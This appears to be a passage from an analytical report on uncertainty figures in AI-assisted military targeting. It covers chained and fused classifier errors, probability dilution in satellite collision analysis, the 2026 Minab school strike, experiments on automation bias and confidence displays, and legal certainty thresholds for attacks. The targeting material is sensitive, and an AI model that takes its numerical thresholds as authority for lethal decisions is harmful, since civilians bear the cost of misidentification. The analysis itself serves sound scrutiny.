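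Reed treats plus or minus u as limits that contain the exact value, which causes a separate problem because limits combine differently from standard uncertainties. If 3 and 4 metres were firm limits, the firm limit for their sum would be 7 metres, whatever the correlation. The formula gives 5 metres for independent errors. If those errors were spread evenly between their limits, the total would be off by more than 5 metres one time in twelve. A contractor who combined Reed's definition with Reed's formula would therefore promise a limit that the error could exceed.

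The formula does not work for labels, because a small change in an image either leaves the label alone or switches it. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the switch. A classifier's score does change smoothly, so an engineer could use the formula to work out that camera noise moves a score of 80% by about 4 points. But that figure describes the uncertainty in the score, not the chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

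To calculate the probability that the target is correct, somebody has to model what happens when each component fails. Suppose the label is right 95% of the time when the video is genuine, and never when an enemy has altered it. The probability that the target is correct is then about 94% if the chance of tampering is 1%, but 76% if it is 20%. Probably nobody has counted enough cases of tampering to choose between those two estimates, and calculations further down the chain can't make up for the missing data.

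### Chains of labels

Suppose the detector, the classifier and the database match are each right about 95 of 100 vehicles, and the commander needs all three to be right. If all three fail on the same 5 vehicles, the chain is right 95% of the time. If no two fail on the same vehicle, 15 vehicles have an error and the chain is right 85% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chain is right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 of the time, or about 86%.

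So three figures of 95% leave a range of ten percentage points, and the range is much wider for longer chains. Twenty steps at 95% give a combined probability of 36% if they are independent, but without that assumption it can be anything from 0% to 95%.

Multiplying the reliabilities of the steps gives the exact reliability of the chain if testers run the steps in order on the same vehicles and measure each step only on the cases where the earlier steps were right. This holds however the errors are related. But such a test already runs the whole chain, so testers could simply count its correct results, which is what the testing specialists ask for. Multiplying figures that separate contractors measured on separate datasets is not guaranteed to give the chain's reliability.

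### When two classifiers agree

In a chain, extra steps lower reliability. Fusion, which combines several opinions about the same thing, is supposed to raise it. The rule for two independent classifiers uses odds:

fused odds = O₁ × O₂ / O₀,

where O₁ and O₂ are the odds from the two classifiers and O₀ is the odds before either of them looked. If launchers and other vehicles are equally common, O₀ is 1. Two classifiers that each say 90% each give odds of 9 to 1, the fused odds are 81 to 1, and the fused probability is nearly 99%.

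Dividing by O₀ keeps the base rate from being counted twice. If 90% of the vehicles on the road are launchers, two classifier outputs of 90% add no information from the images, and the fused probability stays at 90%.

The independence of the classifiers' errors matters more. Suppose again that half the vehicles are launchers, and that each classifier labels 90% of the launchers and 10% of the other vehicles as launchers. When both classifiers label a vehicle as a launcher, the chance that they are right depends on how the second classifier's errors relate to the first's.

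| Second classifier | Chance that both are right |
|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 98.8% |
| Copies the first in half of all cases, otherwise independent | 94.0% |
| Always copies the first | 90.0% |
| Unknown relationship | Between 89% and 100% |

If one classifier copies the other in half the cases, joint mistakes are about five times as common as they would be if the two were independent. Training two networks on the same images, or giving them images taken through the same haze, can have a similar effect. Intelligence analysts call the human version circular reporting, in which two reports turn out to come from one source. A data field that holds only "90%" would be identical in every row of the table.

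### Simulation, bounds and subjective logic

Engineers have several alternatives to the formula. One is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each input from its range of plausible values, runs the whole chain, records the result and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The method works with curves and with labels, but it is slow. At 20 milliseconds a run, the invented figure used earlier for a classifier, 10,000 runs take more than three minutes, so a crew would need results prepared before the mission. The engineer also has to specify the correlations between inputs, because the simulation does not reveal them.

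Reed suggests that a machine-learning model could estimate the combined uncertainty as a shortcut. She cites work on predicting the Earth's rotation and the positions of satellite-navigation stations, where using known input uncertainties improved the predictions. Somebody would have to check the model's estimate for calibration too.

Analysts can avoid guessing about dependence by using probability bounds, such as the simple range of 85% to 95% for three steps. For quantities such as distance, they use a probability box, a pair of curves that enclose every distribution consistent with what they know. If the boxes for the inputs enclose the truth, so does the box for the result. The bounds can be wide, and a commander can't do much with "between 0% and 95%". That range is still more defensible than 36% when nobody has studied how the steps fail together.

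Subjective logic, the evidence-counting method used in Kaplan and colleagues' peacekeeping example, carries both a probability and the strength of the evidence for it through the chain. Suppose 8 out of 8 past convoys arrived safely on one route, and 899 out of 998 did on another. The method gives both routes a 90% chance of being safe, but the standard deviation of that estimate is 9 percentage points for the first and 0.9 for the second.

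Kaplan and colleagues passed such pairs through a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities. In simulations, the calculated uncertainty matched the actual accuracy well. But the calculation also relies on a straight-line approximation, and in 2018 it worked only for yes-or-no variables in networks with at most one path between any two of them. If fog affects a camera and a laser sensor that both feed one identification, two paths connect the fog to the identification. The 2018 version therefore excluded this common form of shared error, though they were working on an extension.

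### How worse tracking can lower the calculated risk

Satellite operators already do something close to what Reed proposes. They propagate tracking uncertainty into a probability that two objects will collide, then compare that probability with a threshold. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) showed that this can go badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

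The usual calculation estimates how far apart the objects will be at their closest approach and surrounds that estimate with a bell-shaped distribution. The collision probability is the part of the distribution that falls inside a circle whose radius R is the combined radius of the two objects. When the uncertainty S is equal in each direction and the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability is

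1 − exp(−R² / 2S²).

For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, the calculation gives these results:

| Tracking uncertainty S | Calculated risk, best estimate a direct hit | Calculated risk, best estimate a 25-metre separation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 12% | 0.6% |
| 20 m | 3% | 1.4% |
| 100 m | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 500 m | 0.005% | 0.005% |

In the second column, the risk falls steadily as the tracking gets worse. In the third, it first rises, as expected, and then falls. The risk falls because the distribution spreads over a larger area while the circle stays the same size, so less of the distribution lies inside the circle. Engineers call this *probability dilution*. With an uncertainty of 500 metres, the operator will calculate at least a 99.995% chance of safety whatever the tracking data show, even if the objects are about to collide.

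Balch and colleagues give a case where such a result would make sense. If a tumbling satellite on a collision course fires a thruster in a random direction, a bigger push makes a collision less likely. Poor tracking doesn't change the satellite's path, so it doesn't make a collision less likely.

Even a low alarm threshold misses collisions when tracking uncertainty is large. A NASA group that monitors close approaches treated any calculated risk above 0.044%, about 1 in 2,300, as high. Balch and colleagues calculated how often that threshold would catch two objects on course for a head-on collision. When the uncertainty was ten times the objects' combined radius, it caught 91% of them, and at twenty times it caught 65%. Beyond about 34 times it caught none, because the calculated risk could no longer reach the threshold. For the 5-metre pair, that limit is an uncertainty of about 170 metres,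 and tracking uncertainties are usually in the hundreds of metres.

The *false confidence theorem* generalises the result. It applies to any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution for an unknown fixed quantity, provided the distribution has no infinitely high peak. For any such method, there is some false statement about the quantity that will receive at least 99% belief in at least 95% of datasets. The same is true for any other belief level and frequency below 100%.

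The proof uses a region around the true value so small that the distribution almost never puts more than 1% of its probability there. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, but the distribution nearly always gives it at least 99% probability.

The theorem matters mainly when the small region is the dangerous one, which can happen on the ground as well as in orbit. Suppose a weapon is dangerous within 30 metres, and planners know an aid convoy's position only to within 300 metres in each direction. The calculated chance that the convoy is in danger is at most 0.5%, even if the aim point is exactly the convoy's last reported position. A less accurate report would lower the figure further.

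### Remedies and replies

Balch and colleagues propose replacing the probability with a region around each satellite's estimated position. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains the true position with 99.9% confidence. If the two ellipsoids overlap, or come closer than the satellites' combined radius, the operator moves a satellite or gathers more data. Even if the two position errors are related in some unknown way, both ellipsoids contain their satellites with at least 99.8% confidence, so collisions can occur in at most about 0.2% of close approaches.

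Here worse data make the ellipsoids larger, so the operator gets more alarms instead of fewer, and these use up fuel and analysts' time. The guarantee also holds only if the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, so an unnoticed tracking fault would invalidate it.

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree about the satellite problem but blame the usual Bayesian calculation, not probability distributions in general. They recommend a confidence distribution, which resembles a probability distribution but is constructed so that its intervals have the right coverage. In their example, a distance below 2.00 means a collision. The true distance is 1.99, but the measured distance is 5.00, with a standard uncertainty of 2.50 in each direction. The Bayesian method gives a collision probability of just under 5%, while the confidence distribution gives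 22% confidence in a collision. Over repeated measurements at that true distance, the confidence distribution wrongly gives more than 95% confidence in safety only about 5% of the time.

They add that well-informed satellite analysts already know about dilution and treat a high calculated probability as a warning, but don't treat a low one as proof of safety. That is a sensible rule for military users too.

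One detail of their reply is a problem for Reed's proposal. Each coordinate of the satellites' separation has a valid confidence distribution, but combining the two in the ordinary way doesn't give the right distribution for the distance. The analyst has to start from how the measured distance itself would vary. Correct metadata on every input therefore doesn't guarantee a correct figure for the result, even with two independent inputs and a known formula.

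Researchers still dispute how widely the theorem applies. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that it does not apply to confidence distributions that assign non-zero probability to a single value, such as a distance of zero. According to *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025), the cause of false confidence is still unresolved. One conjecture is that it tends to arise when the claim concerns a non-linear function of the estimated quantities, and a distance is such a function.

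A Bayesian can also answer that the low figures may be calibrated. If true separations are spread evenly over the area, about 1 in 800 close approaches with a calculated risk of 0.12% will end in a collision. This is a fair defence of the figure as a long-run frequency, but it doesn't help an operator who reads 0.12% as "safe" and gets no warning of that one collision.

### The school in Minab

All these methods start from uncertainties that somebody has stated. They cannot account for an out-of-date record that nobody has marked as doubtful. This seems to have happened before the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. Airwars counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, and other counts exceed 170.

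The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, when Newsweek published O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. What is known comes from preliminary findings, officials who spoke to reporters, and public images. These agree on the main points:

- The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the building a military target because it was once part of the naval base next door. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security.
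- An analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises press investigations, adds that officials reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database, and that the imagery they used was seven years old.
- The school had a website, and playground markings were visible in satellite images from the months before the strike, as Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found.

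According to The New York Times (2026), it was still not known in March why nobody had double-checked the outdated data behind the coordinates. The Decoder also reports that it is unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

AI's role in the strike has not been established. In March, officials said that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and pointed to human error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reported the same view from former officials and people familiar with the campaign. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) writes that the school went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear.

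In September, Bloomberg reported that people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review cited excessive reliance on AI as one cause of the strike on an Iranian school, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), the headline of a partisan newsletter's summary of that report, goes further than the findings the summary describes. Some Central Command staff had reportedly expected Maven, the targeting software, to flag stale intelligence. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

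None of these accounts establishes whether an AI model first proposed the school as a target, whether any model assessed an image of it, or whether the software displayed a confidence figure. They also can't show that a slower human review would have caught the mistake, since earlier reviews missed it.

Nothing published points to a sensor error. If the coordinates were accurate to a few metres, a propagation formula would have given a small uncertainty for the location of the wrong target. The repeated reviews could also have given false reassurance. If each reviewer started from the same record, their agreement provided little more evidence than a single review, as with the classifiers that copy each other. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged".

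An analyst could try to estimate the chance that a record is out of date. If 1% of buildings changed use each year (an invented rate), a seven-year-old record would have about a 7% chance of being wrong, and a list of 1,000 such records would contain about 68 mistakes. That would justify checking old records first, but the figure would be the same for every building of that age, whereas the analyst's note was about this building in particular.

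Storing the date of the last check with each record would take little space, and software could compare old records with newer sources. Some targeting experts have suggested comparing them automatically with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, Erfan reports.

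## Do people decide better when shown uncertainty?

Confidence figures and warnings about stale records are useful only if they help the people who see them make better decisions. Reed expects the figures to build trust and help commanders "orient better and decide faster", but a display can increase trust without improving decisions.

Suppose software labels 100 vehicles and gets 80 right. An operator accepts or rejects each label, and decides correctly by accepting a right label or rejecting a wrong one. These invented figures show three possible results:

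| | Right labels accepted, of 80 | Wrong labels accepted, of 20 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty display | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Display that raises trust | 78 | 18 | 80 |
| Display that matches trust to reliability | 76 | 4 | 92 |

In the second row, a trust questionnaire would record an improvement, although the operator decides no better than before. In the third row, the operator relies on the software more when it is right and less when it is wrong. This usually improves decisions, but an operator may know exactly which labels are doubtful and still have no time to check them.

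### Pilots and a system's changing confidence

The best direct evidence for Reed comes from civil aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous.

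Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, estimated the system's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse a first response that didn't work.

The experiment therefore found both better-matched trust and better decisions. It also compared the two options that Reed and the testing specialists disagree about, a single figure from a test report and a figure for the case at hand, and the second worked better. However, a pilot who responds wrongly to ice feels the aircraft getting worse within seconds and can try something else, whereas a crew that has misidentified a truck gets no such signal before the missile lands.

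The type of aid also matters. *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* describes another icing experiment, in which 27 pilots each flew 20 approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which tells the pilot what to do. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the display was accurate and worse when it was inaccurate, and the loss was particularly large with the command display.

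Some invented figures show what this means for a buyer. Suppose operators decide correctly 80% of the time without an aid, 95% of the time when an aid gives them right advice, and 50% of the time when it gives them wrong advice. If the aid is right in a share p of cases, they will decide correctly in

0.95p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.45p

of cases. That exceeds 80% only if the aid is right more than two-thirds of the time. An aid that is right 90% of the time in tests would raise correct decisions to 90.5%, but if its accuracy fell to 60% in a new country, correct decisions would fall to 77%. A good confidence display could soften the loss by warning operators when the aid is likely to be wrong. A display that stayed at 90% while accuracy fell would probably make the loss worse.

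Users' preferences are a poor guide for a programme office choosing between displays. In a helicopter navigation experiment, eight pilots found the best solution in 14 of 16 abnormal situations with a basic display, in 14 of 16 with a display of all the workable routes, and in 6 of 16 with a display that suggested a single route. The pilots still preferred the single suggestion, especially in the abnormal situations.

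### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Either can lead to deaths. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

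Their own experiment compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022. Both groups had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they played ten scored rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds for each image and some features partly or wholly hidden.

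In each round, participants first gave their own answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still going through it. They called this a difference in confidence, but participants saw no percentage.

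| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, share of easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
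| Switched when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, perhaps partly because they were better at the task. A civilian who gets 52% right on a choice between two options is almost guessing, and has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to AI, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

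Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI probably helped, though they acknowledge that their design cannot prove it. Their statistical model gives the idea little support, because neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. The two groups' average trust scores were also nearly the same (0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians, on a scale from 0 to 1), so a trust survey would have missed most of the difference in behaviour.

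They also conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the 44% figure is weak evidence for this. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 519 rounds. The figure is based on 516 rounds, almost the same number, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was already right, and so had nothing to change, would then count as having rejected correct advice. Because 77% of practice answers were correct, such cases probably account for most of the 44% figure.

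The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to a military standard. Cadets switched almost twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested, while matched civilians switched at almost the same rate either way. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were responding to a description that carried no information about the advice. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible to give more weight to a tested system outside the laboratory. But the cadets would presumably respond to an unchecked "95%" in the same way as they did to the uninformative description.

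Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to targeting. Participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, so they had something to compare it with. An operator whose screen shows the image, the label and the percentage together has no independent first answer, so automation bias could be more common in targeting. The experiment also tested only whether people acted on wrong advice, not whether they failed to act because the system raised no alarm. An uncertainty figure can't help with the second kind of error, because the system gives no figure for an object it misses.

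### Words, percentages and lists

Reed suggests showing operators words such as "likely" instead of percentages. Neither the icing experiments nor the West Point experiment compared the two formats, but some consequences of the choice follow from what each can express.

If "likely" stood for anything from 55% to 80%, an operator would see the same word for a vehicle at 56% and another at 79%, and could not tell which met a commander's minimum of 75%. Readers may also attach different ranges to a word unless a published scale fixes them, as the US intelligence agencies' scale does. Words are therefore poorly suited to Reed's own proposal to set numerical thresholds. Their advantage is that they don't suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The difference between 93% and 95% means very little when a change in the share of launchers on a road can turn a stated 95% into 16%.

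A language model that expresses doubt in a sentence has the same problem, and its doubt is also useful only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. A model that gives nearly every answer more than 90% confidence, as GPT-5.6-sol did in the test described earlier, would express almost no doubt. A model that hedged every answer would be equally uninformative.

Conformal prediction offers a third format, a list of possible labels. "Missile launcher or fuel truck" has a practical advantage over "80% missile launcher", because it tells the operator which confusion to rule out. The danger lies in lists with only one label, which look like certainty. Suppose a method with 90% coverage processes 1,000 images:

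| Length of list | Images | Lists that contain the true label | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| Two or more labels | 400 | 390 | 97.5% |
| All lists | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The method meets its guarantee on average, but 90 of the 600 one-label lists are wrong, and operators are most likely to accept a label without checking when it is the only one listed. A trial of such lists should therefore report how well users do on one-label lists separately.

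Showing a separate figure for each decision can hide the total risk, whatever the format. A commander might accept a 5% chance of error on one target. If the figures are calibrated, a list of 1,000 such targets will contain about 50 errors, and the commander might refuse to approve that many. In a simulated flight through storms, novices made better decisions when shown an estimate of the total risk along the route. A targeting display could likewise show the expected number of errors in a list before anyone approves it.

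### Volume and time in the Iran campaign

Kahn and colleagues gave people a few seconds for a simple comparison of shapes. Real targeting decisions take more thought, but the 2026 campaign against Iran shows how little time there may be for each. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of one every four minutes. They also cite a book on Project Maven that gives a rate of 5,000 targets in a day, or one every 17 seconds.

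Such averages do not give the time spent on each target, because many people can review targets at once. But the software also reduces the number of people. According to Kahn and colleagues, before 2026 twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If twenty people worked 12-hour shifts on 1,000 targets a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people did the work. Central Command's team was probably larger than twenty, so this calculation only indicates how the time per target falls when output rises and staffing shrinks.

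Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a hearing in the US House of Representatives on 16 September warned that human approval may not guarantee human control over decisions made with AI. The witness list in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included representatives of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, a scholar from the Carnegie Endowment and an ethicist from the University of Massachusetts Boston.

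Cooper and the witnesses can both be right, because a person can make every final decision and still be unable to tell good recommendations from bad ones. But the testimony is expert opinion about this risk and does not measure how often reviewers in the campaign approved targets they should have rejected. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that existing tests of AI can't supply that evidence either, because they reveal little about how people use these systems under stress and time pressure and within a chain of command.

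Uncertainty figures could be most useful when reviewers have too many targets to examine them all closely. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 errors, and reviewers have time to examine 200 targets. If they choose at random, they will examine about 20 of the errors. If the 200 targets with the lowest confidence contain 60 of the errors, reviewers who choose those will examine all 60. For this to work, the confidence figures only need to rank the targets roughly.

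The remaining 40 errors have higher confidence, and a ranking makes it less likely that anyone will look at them. An error caused by an out-of-date record, like the one behind the Minab strike, could easily be among them if the confidence figure came only from the image. Reviewers could spend some of their time on a random sample of high-confidence targets. Checking 150 doubtful targets and 50 random others would catch slightly fewer errors that day, but it would show how often the high-confidence targets were wrong.

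Showing more figures can also hinder decisions. If a drone tracked ten vehicles and each of the five steps from camera to strike reported its own uncertainty for each vehicle, the crew would see 50 changing numbers. Marusich (2016), a study of the volume and reliability of information in simulated command posts, cites earlier research in which more information impaired performance when designers ignored its relevance and presentation. Reed's requirement that every weapon system show uncertainty in its user interface makes this a real risk. A system can store all the metadata without showing it to everyone.

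### Does a number make people defer?

Some critics expect a percentage to increase deference, because it makes a guess look like a measurement. The cadets' response to an uninformative description and the losses with command displays both support them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) also found that people overtrusted an AI adviser in a simulated task where they had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians. In the first experiment, it made no difference whether the adviser was a physical robot or appeared on a screen, so changing its form may do little to reduce overtrust.

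Better software may even make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, since checking seems like wasted effort when the last 200 answers were right, but it means that people may miss the rare errors that a very good system makes.

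Advocates of uncertainty figures reply that design and training determine how people respond. The icing experiments are good evidence for the role of design, because a confidence figure that changed with conditions made pilots more willing to abandon a failing response instead of deferring to the system. Kahn and colleagues also point to research in which the most effective designs made users engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were oversimplified or took too much mental effort could make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

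The argument about training is weaker. The results of Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey resembled the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short briefing on what percentages mean might therefore do harm, by making operators more confident without making them better at spotting errors. Training also cannot correct a bad rule. If standing procedures require staff to accept any output above 90%, they defer because they are following the rule, and improving their judgement will not change that.

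On balance, showing operators a number is likely to make them defer more to the system if the number is fixed, unchecked, or attached to a single recommended action. It can reduce deference if it varies with the system's real reliability, particularly if operators record their own judgement first and have an independent way to check.

### Which displays have evidence for which users

The case for showing a system's confidence as it changes is strongest for aircrew. The evidence extends most naturally to tasks where the crew soon learns whether an action worked, such as handling a faulty sensor or a navigation problem. The West Point results suggest that telling junior officers about a system's testing will affect how much they rely on it, so it is important that the information is true. The results don't show that a percentage on each output would improve decisions.

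Image analysts with more targets than they have time to check have good reason to want them ranked by confidence, but the argument is arithmetical, and a trial is still needed to show that they catch more errors with the ranking. Reed's mission commander, who receives one combined percentage and decides whether to engage, differs even more from the people in these experiments, because the commander would be judging the output of a whole chain of systems, usually without quick feedback.

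Armed forces could test such displays fairly cheaply. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes a method for testing software that helps soldiers recognise targets. A tactical map shows the uncertainty about each target's identity, either as a label or as a dot that reveals more when the user points to it. A simulated battle runs on the map and pauses at decision points so that researchers can assess what users understand and decide.

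A study needs enough trials as well as a sound method. Suppose a new display is meant to halve the share of wrong labels that operators accept, from 8% to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement with the usual statistical test, researchers would need to show operators about 550 wrong labels with each display, old and new. If each operator saw five, the study would need 110 operators per display, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

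## Can a certainty threshold authorise action?

Reed's scheme needs a minimum certainty for each class of action. Even if every displayed figure were right, somebody would still have to choose that minimum, and data about the classifier is not enough to determine what it should be.

### The rule behind a threshold

Let p be the probability that a vehicle is a missile launcher. A strike is then a mistake with probability 1 − p, and holding fire is a mistake with probability p. If a mistaken strike has a cost of W and a missed launcher a cost of M, the expected costs are:

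- strike: (1 − p) × W
- hold fire: p × M

Striking has the lower expected cost when

p > W / (W + M).

Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| How bad a mistaken strike is, compared with a missed target | Minimum certainty |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 3 times as bad | 75% |
| 19 times as bad | 95% |
| 99 times as bad | 99% |
| 999 times as bad | 99.9% |

A commander who requires at least 95% certainty before a strike has decided, knowingly or not, that one mistaken strike is as bad as 19 missed launchers. That ratio is a judgement about what lives and military advantage are worth, so an engineer can't check it by counting labelled images.

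The ratio also changes with the situation. Suppose a mistaken strike on a lone truck is 99 times as bad as missing a parked launcher, so the minimum is 99%. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, missing it might be 33 times as bad as missing a parked one, which would lower the ratio to 3 and the minimum to 75%. If the truck is next to a clinic, the ratio and the minimum both rise. A single minimum for "strikes on vehicles" would be wrong in most of these cases.

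The right minimum also depends on the alternative. Reed's space catalogue enters matches above 95% automatically, and the alternative is to have a person check them. Suppose a check takes three minutes and never fails, and correcting a wrong entry takes an hour. Automatic entry then saves time only if the chance of error is below 3/60, or 5%, which gives Reed's minimum of 95%. If correcting a wrong entry took ten hours, the minimum would be 99.5%.

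### Waiting for another look

A drone crew can often keep watching instead of choosing at once between striking and leaving. Suppose another look would settle what the vehicle is, but a launcher has a chance q of escaping in the meantime. The only loss from waiting is a launcher that gets away, so the expected cost is p × q × M. Striking at once is better than waiting only if

p > W / (W + qM).

If a mistaken strike is 99 times as bad as a missed launcher, the minimum certainty for an immediate strike is 99% when the launcher is sure to escape and 99.9% when it has a 10% chance of escaping. If it cannot escape, only complete certainty justifies striking before looking again. Real second looks are imperfect, and waiting can expose friendly troops to fire, so waiting is often worth less than in this calculation. But a fixed 99% minimum would authorise an immediate strike at 99.5% certainty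 even in cases where watching for ten more minutes would be clearly better.

### The duty to verify and the rules on doubt

In the law of armed conflict, the duty to verify targets comes mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57, quoted in Wolf (2025), *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. This duty does not end at a particular probability. If a second drone could inspect the truck within two minutes at no risk, a 99% on the screen would not justify skipping the inspection.

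Where doubt remains, a person counts as a civilian under Article 50, and under Article 52 an attacker must presume that a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use.

Lawyers disagree about which objects these rules cover. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, argue that the presumption for objects excludes means of transport. On that reading, it would not protect a truck whose status is in doubt, although Article 50 would still apply to the driver. Schmitt and Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other kinds of object.

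The United States has not ratified the protocol, and until July 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) explains that commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that does not rest on speculation, but after taking feasible precautions they may attack "even if they have some doubt".

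The revised Manual also rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces, and the expected military advantage. These are close to the quantities in the cost rule, but the Manual puts no numbers on them. A 95% minimum would therefore be a Pentagon policy added to what the law requires.

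The United States has set certainty thresholds as policy before, in words rather than numbers. US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, under a rule called positive identification. A 2013 policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". Schmitt and Schauss observe, from teaching the rules to soldiers, that the word "positive" wrongly suggests that the law itself has a fixed threshold. A number on a screen could easily strengthen that impression.

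### Can legal certainty be a number?

Schmitt and Schauss themselves express the legal judgement as a formula. They would allow an attack when

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm).

The left side is the value of the effect the attacker wants, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. The right side is the weight of the harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target, multiplied by the probability of causing that harm. P(effect) has three parts: the probability that the identification is right, the probability that the weapon destroys the target, and the strength of the link between destroying it and the effect. If the weapon works equally well on either kind of target and destruction always produces the effect, the formula reduces to the cost rule above.

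A threshold on identification leaves out the other parts. Suppose the harm from a mistake counts as nine times the value of killing an enemy commander, so the minimum certainty for attacking is 90%. If there is an even chance that a capable deputy takes over at once, the expected value of killing the commander halves and the minimum rises to about 95%, but the classifier's score stays the same.

Schmitt and Schauss reject both a fixed threshold and mechanical use of the formula, because nobody can state the value of an attack's effect mathematically. Mechanical use would also produce results that the law forbids, since the formula itself does not rule out speculative attacks. If a target were worth nine times the harm from a mistake, the minimum certainty would be 10%, and the formula would permit an attack on someone who was 90% likely to be a civilian.

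The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss summarise, argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe that the target is lawful. The evidence for this must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and there must be enough evidence to justify forming a belief. Above this minimum, the required certainty rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because Haque thinks it is morally worse to kill an innocent person than to spare a dangerous one who may kill an innocent.

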